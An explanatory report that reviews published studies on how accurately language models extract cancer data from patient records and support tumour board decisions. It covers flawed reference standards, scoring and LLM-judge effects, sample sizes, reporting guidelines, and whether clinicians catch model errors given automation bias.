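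Boards can also disagree about the facts of a case. In *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*, Danish lung cancer specialists discussed 15 difficult cases in their usual teams. All teams agreed on the stage in ten cases, but they agreed on the stage, the aim of treatment and the treatment itself in only three. The staging disputes included how far the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, which models also got wrong in NPC-RubricBench. Most differences over treatment arose because the case descriptions included too little information about the patient's general fitness.

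These comparisons probably exaggerate how much boards differ in practice. The researchers in Denmark chose difficult cases. In *Variation Between Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards in Clinical Staging and Treatment Recommendations*, another study of lung cancer, the boards asked for further tests on most patients, so their plans were provisional and might have converged later.

Still, the variation limits what an agreement rate can show. Suppose two regimens are equally good and a board chooses each half the time. A model that always recommends the same one will match the board in 50% of cases without ever being wrong. Judging how close 82% is to the best possible result would require a second board's decision on the same patients, but Zoller and colleagues had only one decision per patient.

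As in the Mayo Clinic study, a mistake that both sides share counts as a success. HemaGuide works from the summary that doctors prepare for the meeting, so if the summary omits a patient's heart disease, the board and the model may both recommend a drug that damages the heart. The Munich test also excluded 87 cases because diagnostic information was missing, and those are the cases where a system most needs to recognise that it cannot decide.

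Patients do not always get the treatment that a tumor board recommends. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* followed 3,815 cases from three boards at a hospital in Bonn. Doctors carried out 80.1% of the recommendations and departed from 8.3%. The most common reason for departing was the patient's own wish (36.5%), followed by the patient's death (26%) and a doctor's decision because of other illnesses or side effects (24.1%). A model that always matched these boards would have recommended the same treatments, including those that patients refused.

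## How far can the published error rates be trusted?

Error rates for extraction, like rates of agreement with a tumour board, depend on who supplied the reference answers, what rule determined whether two answers matched, and which patients the researchers sampled.

### Mistakes in the reference standard

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, checked the reference standard as well as the model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to fill in a 61-field research form from German notes on patients who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Hospital staff had already filled in the same form. For the ten test patients, a medical physicist checked the staff's entries against the notes and changed about 7.5% of the entries, mostly dates of diagnosis and of the first fitness assessment. The researchers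 then scored the model against the corrected entries.

| Corrected reference | Model's answer | Share of test values |
|---|---|---|
| A value | The same value | 79.0% |
| "Unknown" | "Unknown" | 4.8% |
| A value | A different value | 8.6% |
| A value | "Unknown" | 2.0% |
| "Unknown" | A value | 3.0% |
| Blank | A value | 2.5% |

The first two rows add up to the published match rate of 83.8%. Counting every mismatch as an error gives an error rate of about 16%, while counting only contradictory values gives 8.6%.

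Measured against the same corrected entries, the model had an error rate of 16% and the routine data 7.5%. Subtracting the second figure from the first would be wrong, because the test reference already includes the corrections. The true error rate of the routine data may be higher, because a checker who starts from an existing entry can easily overlook its errors.

The researchers spot-checked the reference only for the 90 patients they used to develop their prompts. For 24 of these patients, the model supplied a date for the first fitness assessment but the database had none. The researchers reread the notes and found a date for 23 of the 24. The model's date was correct in 14 cases, all of which the original scoring had counted as errors.

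Reference standards for cancer records often contain errors. Excluding five undecided cases, the original labels in the Mayo Clinic study were right for about 92% of the patients and the agent was right for about 95%. Holmes and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy for the jaw damage labels, but their own count of 25 wrong labels among 229 patients gives 89.1%. They also cite an audit of a head and neck cancer registry that had recorded only 61% of recurrences and was more likely to miss late ones. A model tested against that registry would be marked wrong for each recurrence it found that the registry had missed.

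Like CIViC's curators, annotators who label data specifically for a test make mistakes. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), pairs of clinicians annotated 11 cancer records. Four records needed a further decision, one because a clinician had got the TNM stage wrong. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025), several apparent model errors turned out to be events that the annotators had missed or mislabelled.

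### How reference errors change a score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the surgical margin was involved, and gets 100 wrong, so its true accuracy is 90%. Suppose also that the reference standard has 50 wrong answers. The published score depends on how many of these errors fall on the same questions, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match, so the model's answer is scored as correct.

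| Questions both get wrong | Published accuracy | Accuracy after experts recheck only the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 90.5% |
| 25 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If the errors are independent, the model will be wrong on about 10% of the reference's 50 errors, which is the second row. The model and the reference then agree on 855 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the score is 86.0%, four points too low. If the model makes all the same mistakes as the people who prepared the reference, the score is five points too high. For yes-or-no questions, the relation is:

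published accuracy = true accuracy − reference error rate + 2 × share both get wrong

Annotators and the model are likely to make the same error when the record is misleading, for example because doctors kept copying forward an outdated diagnosis. This is also likely when annotators start from a model's draft. When both get a date wrong, their answers often differ, so mistakes on the same date raise the model's score less.

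The last column shows how much a score can still be overstated after a review like the Mayo Clinic's, which covered only the disagreements. Also checking a random sample of the agreements would reveal shared errors. In the third row, 25 of the 900 agreements are wrong, so a sample of 200 would probably contain about five or six of them.

### What counts as a match

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, show how much the scoring rule matters. They gave open models the complete records of 183 patients in one Finnish hospital region and asked up to 21 questions per patient about breast cancer, such as which side the tumour was on. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, did best when the questions were asked in their main wording.

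A program first graded the answers, accepting each one that contained the expected option and no competing option. It flagged 78 of the 1,664 answers as wrong, and an oncologist then reviewed those.

| Definition of an error | Errors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fails the text match | 78 | 4.7% |
| Oncologist also judges it wrong | 63 | 3.8% |
| Oncologist judges it clinically significant | 48 | 2.9% |

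Errors counted as clinically significant if they could influence diagnosis, treatment or other care. The oncologist cleared 15 answers that had been marked as errors, either because the program had missed an acceptable wording or because the original label was wrong. Clinically significant errors occurred in 2.9% of answers. Patients had nine questions each on average, so there was about one such error for every four patients.

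The researchers also asked every question a second time in different words, and in 16 cases one wording produced the right answer while the other produced a clinically significant error.

The true rate could be higher than 2.9%. The oncologist did not review most of the 1,586 answers that passed the text match, and had written the reference labels. The test also left out difficult questions. The oncologist had labelled the records twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the other 242 questions before the test because the oncologist had not settled on an answer to score against. If the model had been right on half of those questions, its accuracy would have been 89.6% instead of 95.3%. Doctors will ask such questions too.

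Exact matching is a particular problem for dates because it can count a correctly read date as an error. In the Tübingen test, nine of the ten reference dates of diagnosis fall on the first of a month, which suggests that the notes often gave only a month and year. A model that chose the fifteenth for such a note would be marked wrong even though it had read the note correctly. The Tübingen team also recorded which dates fell within 14 days of the reference, but all four wrong diagnosis dates in the test set were outside that margin, between 18 days and about ten months off.

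### Models as graders

Text matching does not work for long answers, so many researchers use a second language model as the grader, or *judge*, as in NPC-RubricBench.

A judge can find about as many errors as human reviewers while marking different ones, so similar totals don't show that the judge is accurate. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 52 notes, looking for errors in the timing of events. The reviewers found 608 errors and the judge found 602, but the reviewers had not marked 200 of the judge's errors. The judge also missed 169 of 175 errors in which the system had assigned too specific a time to a fact, such as a medicine taken before admission.

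Other judges flag too much. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a judge decided whether a text stated that a patient had a certain diagnosis. In a sample of 300 texts, 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were false, and it missed no stated diagnoses. The same judge had also prepared reference labels, and a person who reviewed 186 positive labels that rested only on symptoms found 118 of them (63%) wrong. If a judge makes the same mistake in the reference and in the grading, a wrong answer can match a wrong label, as in the last row of the worked example.

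But LLM judges also find errors that people miss. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), experts ruled on 834 disputed sections of text, including 389 in which only GPT-5 had reported a factual error. Most of the 834 did contain an error, but this does not give GPT-5's own success rate, because the total also includes 402 sections on which the human annotators disagreed.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the same judge model throughout a study and choosing one from a different family than the model being tested, because models can strongly prefer their own family's output. It also recommends having people grade a sample and reporting how often they agree with one another. The *CliniCIRCA* result suggests also comparing each type of error separately.

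### Are people better?

An error rate of 5% may be good or bad, depending on how well a person would do with the same documents. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared three local models with a research assistant on 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. The reports concerned endometriosis, a benign disease, but the task was much like filling in a cancer form. Each report had 185 fields, and an expert sonographer's double-checked answers were the reference. The research assistant averaged 98.4% and the best model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 86.0%.

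The assistant rarely misunderstood a finding but made data-entry mistakes, such as typing a nodule's three dimensions into one field instead of three. The model handled such mechanical work well but did poorly on fields that required interpretation, especially where the report ruled something out or used an unusual term.

| Type of field | Fields on the form | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
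| Number | 6 | 92.7% |
| Free text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Choice from a list | 157 | 77.3% |

These figures average about 78% when weighted by the number of fields, well below the overall 86.0%. The researchers probably scored the breakdown differently, perhaps by leaving out fields that were blank in both the model's answer and the reference, which count as correct in the overall score.

Li and colleagues suggest letting software check the mechanical fields and having people review the rest, which on this form is 176 fields. The model made about 26 mistakes per report compared with three for the assistant, so their differing error patterns are not evidence that the two are equally good.

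A test with a newer model supports the same conclusion. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 for easier ones to fill in a heart disease registry for 25 patients. Two trained abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers, and the models matched their consensus on 89.6%. The models' agreement ranged from 96% for simple questions about medicines and events to 62% for questions about when something happened.

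The 89.6% accuracy figure gives every answer equal weight. Accuracy fell to 84.0% when the researchers weighted every question equally, because the easy questions apply to more patients. The abstractors' 98% is also an average over mostly easy questions, and the researchers did not record it by category. The abstractors also had an advantage because the reference was their own consensus. Carta Healthcare, which employs Matheson and Castillo, conducted the study with its own abstractors.

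Experts sometimes disagree so much that a single right answer makes little sense. Kokkas, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, had three experts assess each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. That is a low bar, since two of any three answers to a yes-or-no question must match. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is full, was only 0.34.

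The researchers therefore added each model to the group as an extra expert and tested whether agreement fell. Adding GPT-5 did not measurably reduce agreement, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were too ready to accept that the evidence in a paper met the criteria for causing cancer. This method suits judgements such as the strength of evidence, but it would work poorly for questions such as whether a report says "KRAS G12C", which have one right answer even if two of the three experts misread the report.

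### Samples that are too small or too familiar

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) shows how to work out the number of cases a test needs. If researchers expect a model to be right a share *p* of the time and want a 95% interval of plus or minus *m*, they need:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

With an expected accuracy of 80%, this gives 171 cases for a margin of six percentage points and 1,537 for a margin of two.

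Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the finding, so a rare finding requires a large sample. To measure sensitivity to within six percentage points for a marker that 5% of patients carry, researchers would need 171 carriers, or about 3,400 randomly chosen patients. Few studies in this field come close. Mallick and Roy's study, for example, had 33 reports with an involved margin.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. The Tübingen test set had 61 fields for each of ten patients, but one doctor's unusual abbreviation can cause errors in several fields. The ten patients therefore provide much less information than 610 independent answers would. All ten were treated at one hospital for the same type of cancer. Some fields, such as the study site, had the same value for everyone, so the model's perfect score on them is no evidence that it can read them elsewhere.

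Models may also have been trained on the test data. Hospital records are mostly private, so this risk is greater for published papers, case reports and open databases such as CIViC. GPT-5 recalled little of CIViC without looking it up, but later models may have been trained on more of it, and on test sets that researchers have since published. McKinney and colleagues also warn that test documents can include information from after the decision the model is tested on. If a record contains the letter in which the tumour board chose a drug, a model asked to recommend treatment can copy that choice.

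By the time a study appears, its model is often out of date. The Tübingen and Finnish studies both appeared in 2026, but their main results come from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Their overall error rates are probably higher than those of current models. The pattern of errors seems to change more slowly. Dates and the order of events were still the hardest questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A model's name alone doesn't identify what the researchers tested. To save memory, hospitals can run a model in a compressed form that stores its internal numbers less precisely. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.3% in its standard form, 92.1% with 4-bit numbers and 65.1% with 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit form lowered the score more even though it is the milder compression, so a hospital can't predict the loss without testing its own set-up.

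### Study quality and reporting guidelines

Chen and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 15 of the 24 studies in their scoping review and low in the other nine. Selective reporting, in which researchers try several set-ups or measures and publish the most flattering results, was a concern in 21 studies. Nine studies reported poor accuracy as a limitation of the models. The reviewers found no agreed measure of performance or threshold for acceptable accuracy.

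These risk-of-bias ratings should be treated with caution. The two raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43). Their tool, ROBINS-I, was designed for studies that compare treatments, so a low risk of bias is weak evidence that the reference standard was right. The review did not assess publication bias, so studies with poor results may be underrepresented. The search ended in June 2024, and 18 of the 24 studies tested versions of BERT, an older type of language model.

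The main reporting guideline is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) published in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 apply to every study. Researchers should report, among other things:

- the model's name, version and last date of training
- the dates of the oldest and newest text in the test data
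- how many people labelled the data, their background and how often they agreed
- which data the researchers used to develop their prompts.

These items would let a reader detect several of the problems above, but a study that reports every item can still have a poor reference standard or only ten patients.

Many studies do not report enough detail for readers to check their error rates. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied a reporting checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out their prompts and parts of the data description, and few shared their code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found similar problems in radiology.

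TRIPOD-LLM's developers planned to keep updating it, and in October 2026 McKinney and colleagues still recommended it, alongside FLAIR, a 2026 guideline for radiology. However, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) points out that neither TRIPOD-LLM nor CHART, a guideline for studies of health chatbots, has a dedicated item for model judges or for the software that runs an agent. Model judges and agent software now affect many published scores.

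### What a sound evaluation would contain

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model misses KRAS G12C in its colon cancer records. A random sample of patients would include few carriers, so the hospital should take a couple of hundred carriers from the laboratory's own database, which is also independent of the letters and notes that the model reads. A separate random sample of patients would show how often the model reports the variant when it is absent. The hospital can then combine the two results using the true share of carriers among its patients.

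For fields with no such database, two people should fill in the form independently, without seeing the model's answers. A third person should resolve their disagreements, and the researchers should report any unresolved cases instead of deleting them. The third person should also recheck a random sample of the fields where the model and the reference agree.

The test patients should be consecutive and come from at least two hospitals, and their records should not have been used to develop the prompts. The human comparison would be a clinician working from the same documents under normal time pressure. The results should include omissions and inventions for each field, the share of patients with at least one clinically significant error, and confidence intervals that account for multiple answers from the same patient.

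The researchers should fix the scoring rule and the prompts before the test begins, and record the exact model version, its compression and the date. They should also ask each question in more than one wording. If the hospital later changes any part of the set-up, it should repeat the test on new patients, because the earlier error rate was measured on a different system.

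## Do clinicians catch the errors before they reach a patient?

Most developers of extraction and decision support systems expect a doctor, pharmacist or data abstractor to check the model's output before anyone acts on it. If these reviewers caught nearly every mistake, the model's errors would do little more than take up their time, but if they caught only half, the rest would end up in the patient's file or in front of the tumour board.

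### Planted errors in discharge summaries

Peter May and colleagues tested error detection in oncology by inserting errors into simulated hospital discharge summaries and counting how many each reader found (Targeted Oncology, *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows*, 2026). The errors included wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values. The researchers tested models first on standardised invented cases and then on more complicated documents, with 1,000 invented scenarios in all.

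| Reader | Planted errors found in complex summaries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists, on average | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, run locally | 35.6% |

The three models' detection rates are consistent with a set of 90 planted errors, of which Gemini would have found 88. With a set of that size, Gemini's true detection rate could be from about 92% to 99%. Gemma found fewer errors than the specialists did, which matters to hospitals that need a local model because they cannot send records to a cloud service. All three models date from 2025, and newer local models may do better.

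Targeted Oncology mentions false positives as a concern but gives no rate for them, and it does not report how long the specialists had for each summary. Both affect the comparison, because a model that flagged every sentence would find all the errors, and a specialist with twenty minutes would probably find more errors than one with three minutes. *Train-Time and Test-Time Computation in Large Language Models for Error Detection* reports a different test on medical records, in which GPT-4 had a precision of 0.621 and o1 had a precision of 0.546, so roughly four in ten of their flags were wrong. As with rare markers, false flags would outnumber true ones if only 5% of summaries contained an error and a model wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

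Models can also find mistakes that nobody planted. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* used Gemini and GPT models to audit 28 recently updated guidelines from Onkopedia, a German collection. The models found a median of 16.5 language errors per guideline, including misspelt names of chemotherapy protocols. They found no error that would put a patient's life in immediate danger, but they found mistakes in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. A doctor who used the faulty formula could put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group and choose a different first treatment.

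A planted error often clashes with something else in the document, such as a regimen that doesn't suit the diagnosis, but a model's own mistake may be consistent with the rest of the text. Suppose a model summarises the record of the colon cancer patient from the first section and leaves out her FOLFIRI treatment. The summary would state that her cancer grew after FOLFOX and that FOLFIRI is the next option, as an oncologist would expect. The oncologist could find the mistake only by checking the original notes. The planted error study therefore doesn't show how many such mistakes specialists would catch, or how many of its own mistakes Gemini would find.

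Models may also accept an error when they aren't asked to look for one. According to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), researchers tested 20 models with false medical information. The models were more easily misled when it appeared in realistic discharge notes than in social media conversations.

### Wrong suggestions in cancer care

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard information that contradicts it. The cancer studies that measured it used image software or simulated advice instead of language models, but reviewers had the similar task of deciding whether a suggestion on the screen was right.

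In a 2020 study, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists classified liver cancers from microscope images with and without a model's prediction. The table shows how often they were right.

| Cases | Without the model | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (grade 3) | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |
| Easier (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |

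These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a model must be before it helps. If the model is right in a share *p* of the harder cases, the pathologists' expected accuracy with it is 0.947*p* + 0.310(1 − *p*), which equals their unaided accuracy of 0.76 when *p* is about 0.71. For the easier cases, where unaided pathologists rarely go wrong, the model has to be right about 80% of the time. The estimate is crude because the cases that mislead a model may also be harder for people, so the pathologists may have made some of these errors without it. The 31.0% accuracy when the model is wrong is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.5% to 48.0%.

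Experience gives clinicians some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

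| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the software's suggestion was wrong. The software was fictitious, so the results show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a computer. Radiologists who had used a real tool for months might learn where it fails.

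But learning from experience may be difficult. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated invented patients with an effective drug after an AI system had wrongly labelled some of them as highly sensitive to it. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug to work better in them. Their general attitude to AI and their trust in this system made no difference. A knowledge base entry that wrongly labels a variant "sensitive" could have a similar effect. An oncologist who expects the drug to work may keep prescribing it and interpret an ambiguous scan as a response.

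### Wrong advice from language models

The trials that gave doctors wrong advice from a language model come from general medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received these recommendations unchanged, while the other received a version in which the researchers had deliberately added errors for three of the six patients.

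The group offered unchanged advice from the model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group offered flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

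The average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation because it includes the three patients for whom both groups had the same advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the loss on those was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the loss may come from not having the good advice that helped the other group.

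*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct advice made a right decision about ten times as likely. A model can therefore improve average accuracy and still harm the patients it is wrong about. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises meta-analyses from 2026 that fit this pattern. Clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic outcomes, but the size of the benefit varied widely and the risk of bias was substantial.

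Errors in AI-drafted replies to routine messages can get past reviewers too. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each reply before sending it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that most of the doctors missed significant errors.

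*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with a newer model. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated the rating from the judgements of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit depends on the three models not making the same mistake.

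Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the doctors probably weren't copying the assessments. This similarity is weak evidence that they would have rejected a wrong assessment, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments mostly matched the doctors' own.

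### A chart review with and without a model

There is better evidence that people and models work well together when extracting information than when giving advice. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, studied patients at Mount Sinai in New York whose bowel disease raises their risk of colorectal cancer. The extracted fields included smoking, family history, earlier cancers and dysplasia (abnormal cells that can develop into cancer).

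MedGemma 3 27B, an open model that ran on the hospital's own computers, filled in the fields. Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each reviewed 20 patients. For ten patients they searched the record themselves, and for the other ten they checked and corrected the model's answers. The screen showed each answer with a timeline of the notes it came from, and one click opened the full note with the relevant passage highlighted.

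| | Search by hand | Check the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per patient | 9.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Answers that matched the reference | 142 of 207 (68%) | 185 of 207 (89%) |

The gain in accuracy was 21 percentage points (95% interval, 10 to 32) and was largest for fields that required information from several notes. The two methods were about equally accurate for facts that stand out in the record, such as smoking history.

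The length of the records helps explain why searching by hand did so badly. A typical patient had 279 notes of about 1,500 characters each. That is roughly 70,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read, so nobody could read them all in nine minutes. Neuse and colleagues suggest that a person searching by hand may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention.

It's less clear how much the reviewers added, because the study does not report how many of the model's wrong answers they corrected. In a separate test, MedGemma's average accuracy was 69.3%, counting three fields in which it extracted nothing as zero. It averaged about 92% on the other nine. The two tests covered different sets of fields, so the 92% and the reviewers' 89% aren't directly comparable, but most of the reviewers' accuracy may have come from accepting the model's correct answers.

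The study also does not test how well reviewers find omissions. If the model missed a value, the screen showed nothing for the reviewer to check. The researchers excluded fields with fewer than four mentions because accuracy on rare items is unstable. In oncology, however, a rare variant may determine which drug a patient needs. One clinician prepared the reference answers, and all the patients came from one health system.

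### Links to the source

A link to the source sentence makes checking much faster, which probably also improves safety. Users defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A link also takes the reader to something a pathologist or oncologist wrote, whereas an explanation is more text from the same model.

Explanations of AI advice have a poor record of helping clinicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained important errors.

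Links to the source passage work best when a model has invented a value. If the model records "HER2: positive" and the highlighted passage doesn't mention HER2, the reviewer can delete the value within seconds. As with the melanoma review tool described earlier, links help less when another note contradicts the linked passage, such as one that cancels a FOLFIRI plan.

### Fewer items to check

Doctors have little time to check for errors. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took more than seven minutes to read one simulated primary care record, while a standard appointment in England lasts ten minutes. Simulation studies cited in *For the record* found that clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note from one visit.

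A hospital can reduce the checking by sending only doubtful answers to a person, although in Mallick and Roy's test that still left nine or ten of the 25 fields in each report to review. It can also choose which fields to review by how much they affect treatment. For the colon cancer patient, the KRAS variant, the presence of metastases and the earlier chemotherapy decide her next treatment. An oncologist could check those three against the original documents in a couple of minutes and leave the rest, such as the number of lymph nodes removed two years ago, to a database team.

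*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* makes a related suggestion for software that writes notes from recorded consultations. It advises doctors to concentrate on what the software most often left out, which was social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms patients described. A hospital would need its own list for cancer records, based on errors in its own documents.

### A second reader

Pharmacists already independently verify the dose, route and schedule of a cancer drug before anyone carries out the order, according to *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*. This catches many prescribing mistakes, but a correctly dosed order for panitumumab could still pass if the pharmacist sees only the extracted data and the KRAS result is wrong. To catch an extraction error, the pharmacist has to check the laboratory report too.

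If two specialists each find 47.8% of errors and their misses are independent, together they find about 73%. The actual figure is usually lower because misses are rarely independent, as the same badly written passages confuse different readers. In *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes*, the model's errors overlapped notably with those of human experts, and both made errors on the same ambiguous documentation. This overlap also limits what a model can add as a second reader, though the researchers suggest that disagreement between the model and the existing record can still help identify cases that need review.

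Reading everything twice also takes a lot of time. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* notes that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and that even experienced readers miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences. When the text contains advice instead of facts, second readers may not agree on what counts as an error. In an early test of cancer treatment advice from GPT-3.5, three oncologists all agreed on only 322 of 520 scores (61.9%), according to AuntMinnie's *Are ChatGPT cancer treatment recommendations trustworthy?*

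### Why omissions get through

*For the record* notes that recognising what is missing from an AI-drafted note is harder than correcting what is there. The reviewer has to know or suspect that the missing fact exists. Doctors who edit a note of their own consultation have an advantage because they were in the room. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a ten-week Stanford pilot, physicians could also compare Gemini 2.5 Pro's draft summaries of hospital stays with what they knew of their own patients. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports a low potential for harm, but only 11 physicians took part.

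Reviewers who don't know the patient can't check an extracted form against their own memory. They can verify a blank field only by searching the record again, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

Software can narrow the search for omissions. Doctors normally order a KRAS test for metastatic colorectal cancer, so a simple rule can flag a blank KRAS field in such a patient as a possible omission. The hospital can also compare the form with the laboratory's database, or have a model from a different family search for the few facts that would change treatment. The form should also distinguish between a report that records no test was done and a model that found no result. None of the studies above measured how many omissions these checks would catch.

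### Laws that depend on review

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A tool that displays the OncoKB entry behind its suggestion would help meet this condition. But the basis for recommending sotorasib with panitumumab also includes the facts about the patient, and the database entry doesn't show that the model missed her FOLFIRI. The condition also requires only that clinicians can review the basis, and the trials above suggest that many will not do so thoroughly.

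The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Articles 13 to 15 cover information for the organisations that use a system, human oversight, accuracy and robustness (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can stay aware of automation bias. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), so hospitals can't yet rely on them.

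*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased system in a simulated diagnosis task with invented tissue samples. But the physicians who followed the errors planted in GPT-4o's output had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, so training alone is not a sufficient safeguard. Mukundan and colleagues argue that institutions should have to justify each use of an output with evidence, because a good accuracy score does not show that a decision based on the output is sound.

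In a 2022–2023 survey of 204 oncologists, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Oncologists contend with AI-generated treatment options*, 84.8% said that oncologists needed to be able to explain an AI model's advice. Asked what they would do if the model chose a different regimen from their own, 36.8% said they would present both options and let the patient decide, which was the most common answer. That respects the patient's wishes, but a patient is even less able than the oncologist to notice that one option rests on a misread gene report.

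### Documented harm

The closest documented harm to patients comes from older software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians in one study accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent blood clots, and drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding. The clinicians could have checked the electrocardiogram themselves, and it is much shorter than a cancer record. In another study, false alerts from decision support software increased prescribing errors overall.

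The trials of language models described above gave wrong advice only about invented patients or in simulated tasks, so they could not record an injury. Finding real cases depends on incident reports. Radiation oncology has a system for collecting them, the Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* (Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues, 2026) used 19 of the system's public cases to test whether language models could identify the causes of incidents. An incident reporting system would reveal an extraction error only if someone traced a wrong treatment back to the field the model had filled in. If the model omits information, the patient gets the standard treatment, and nobody may realise there is an incident to report.
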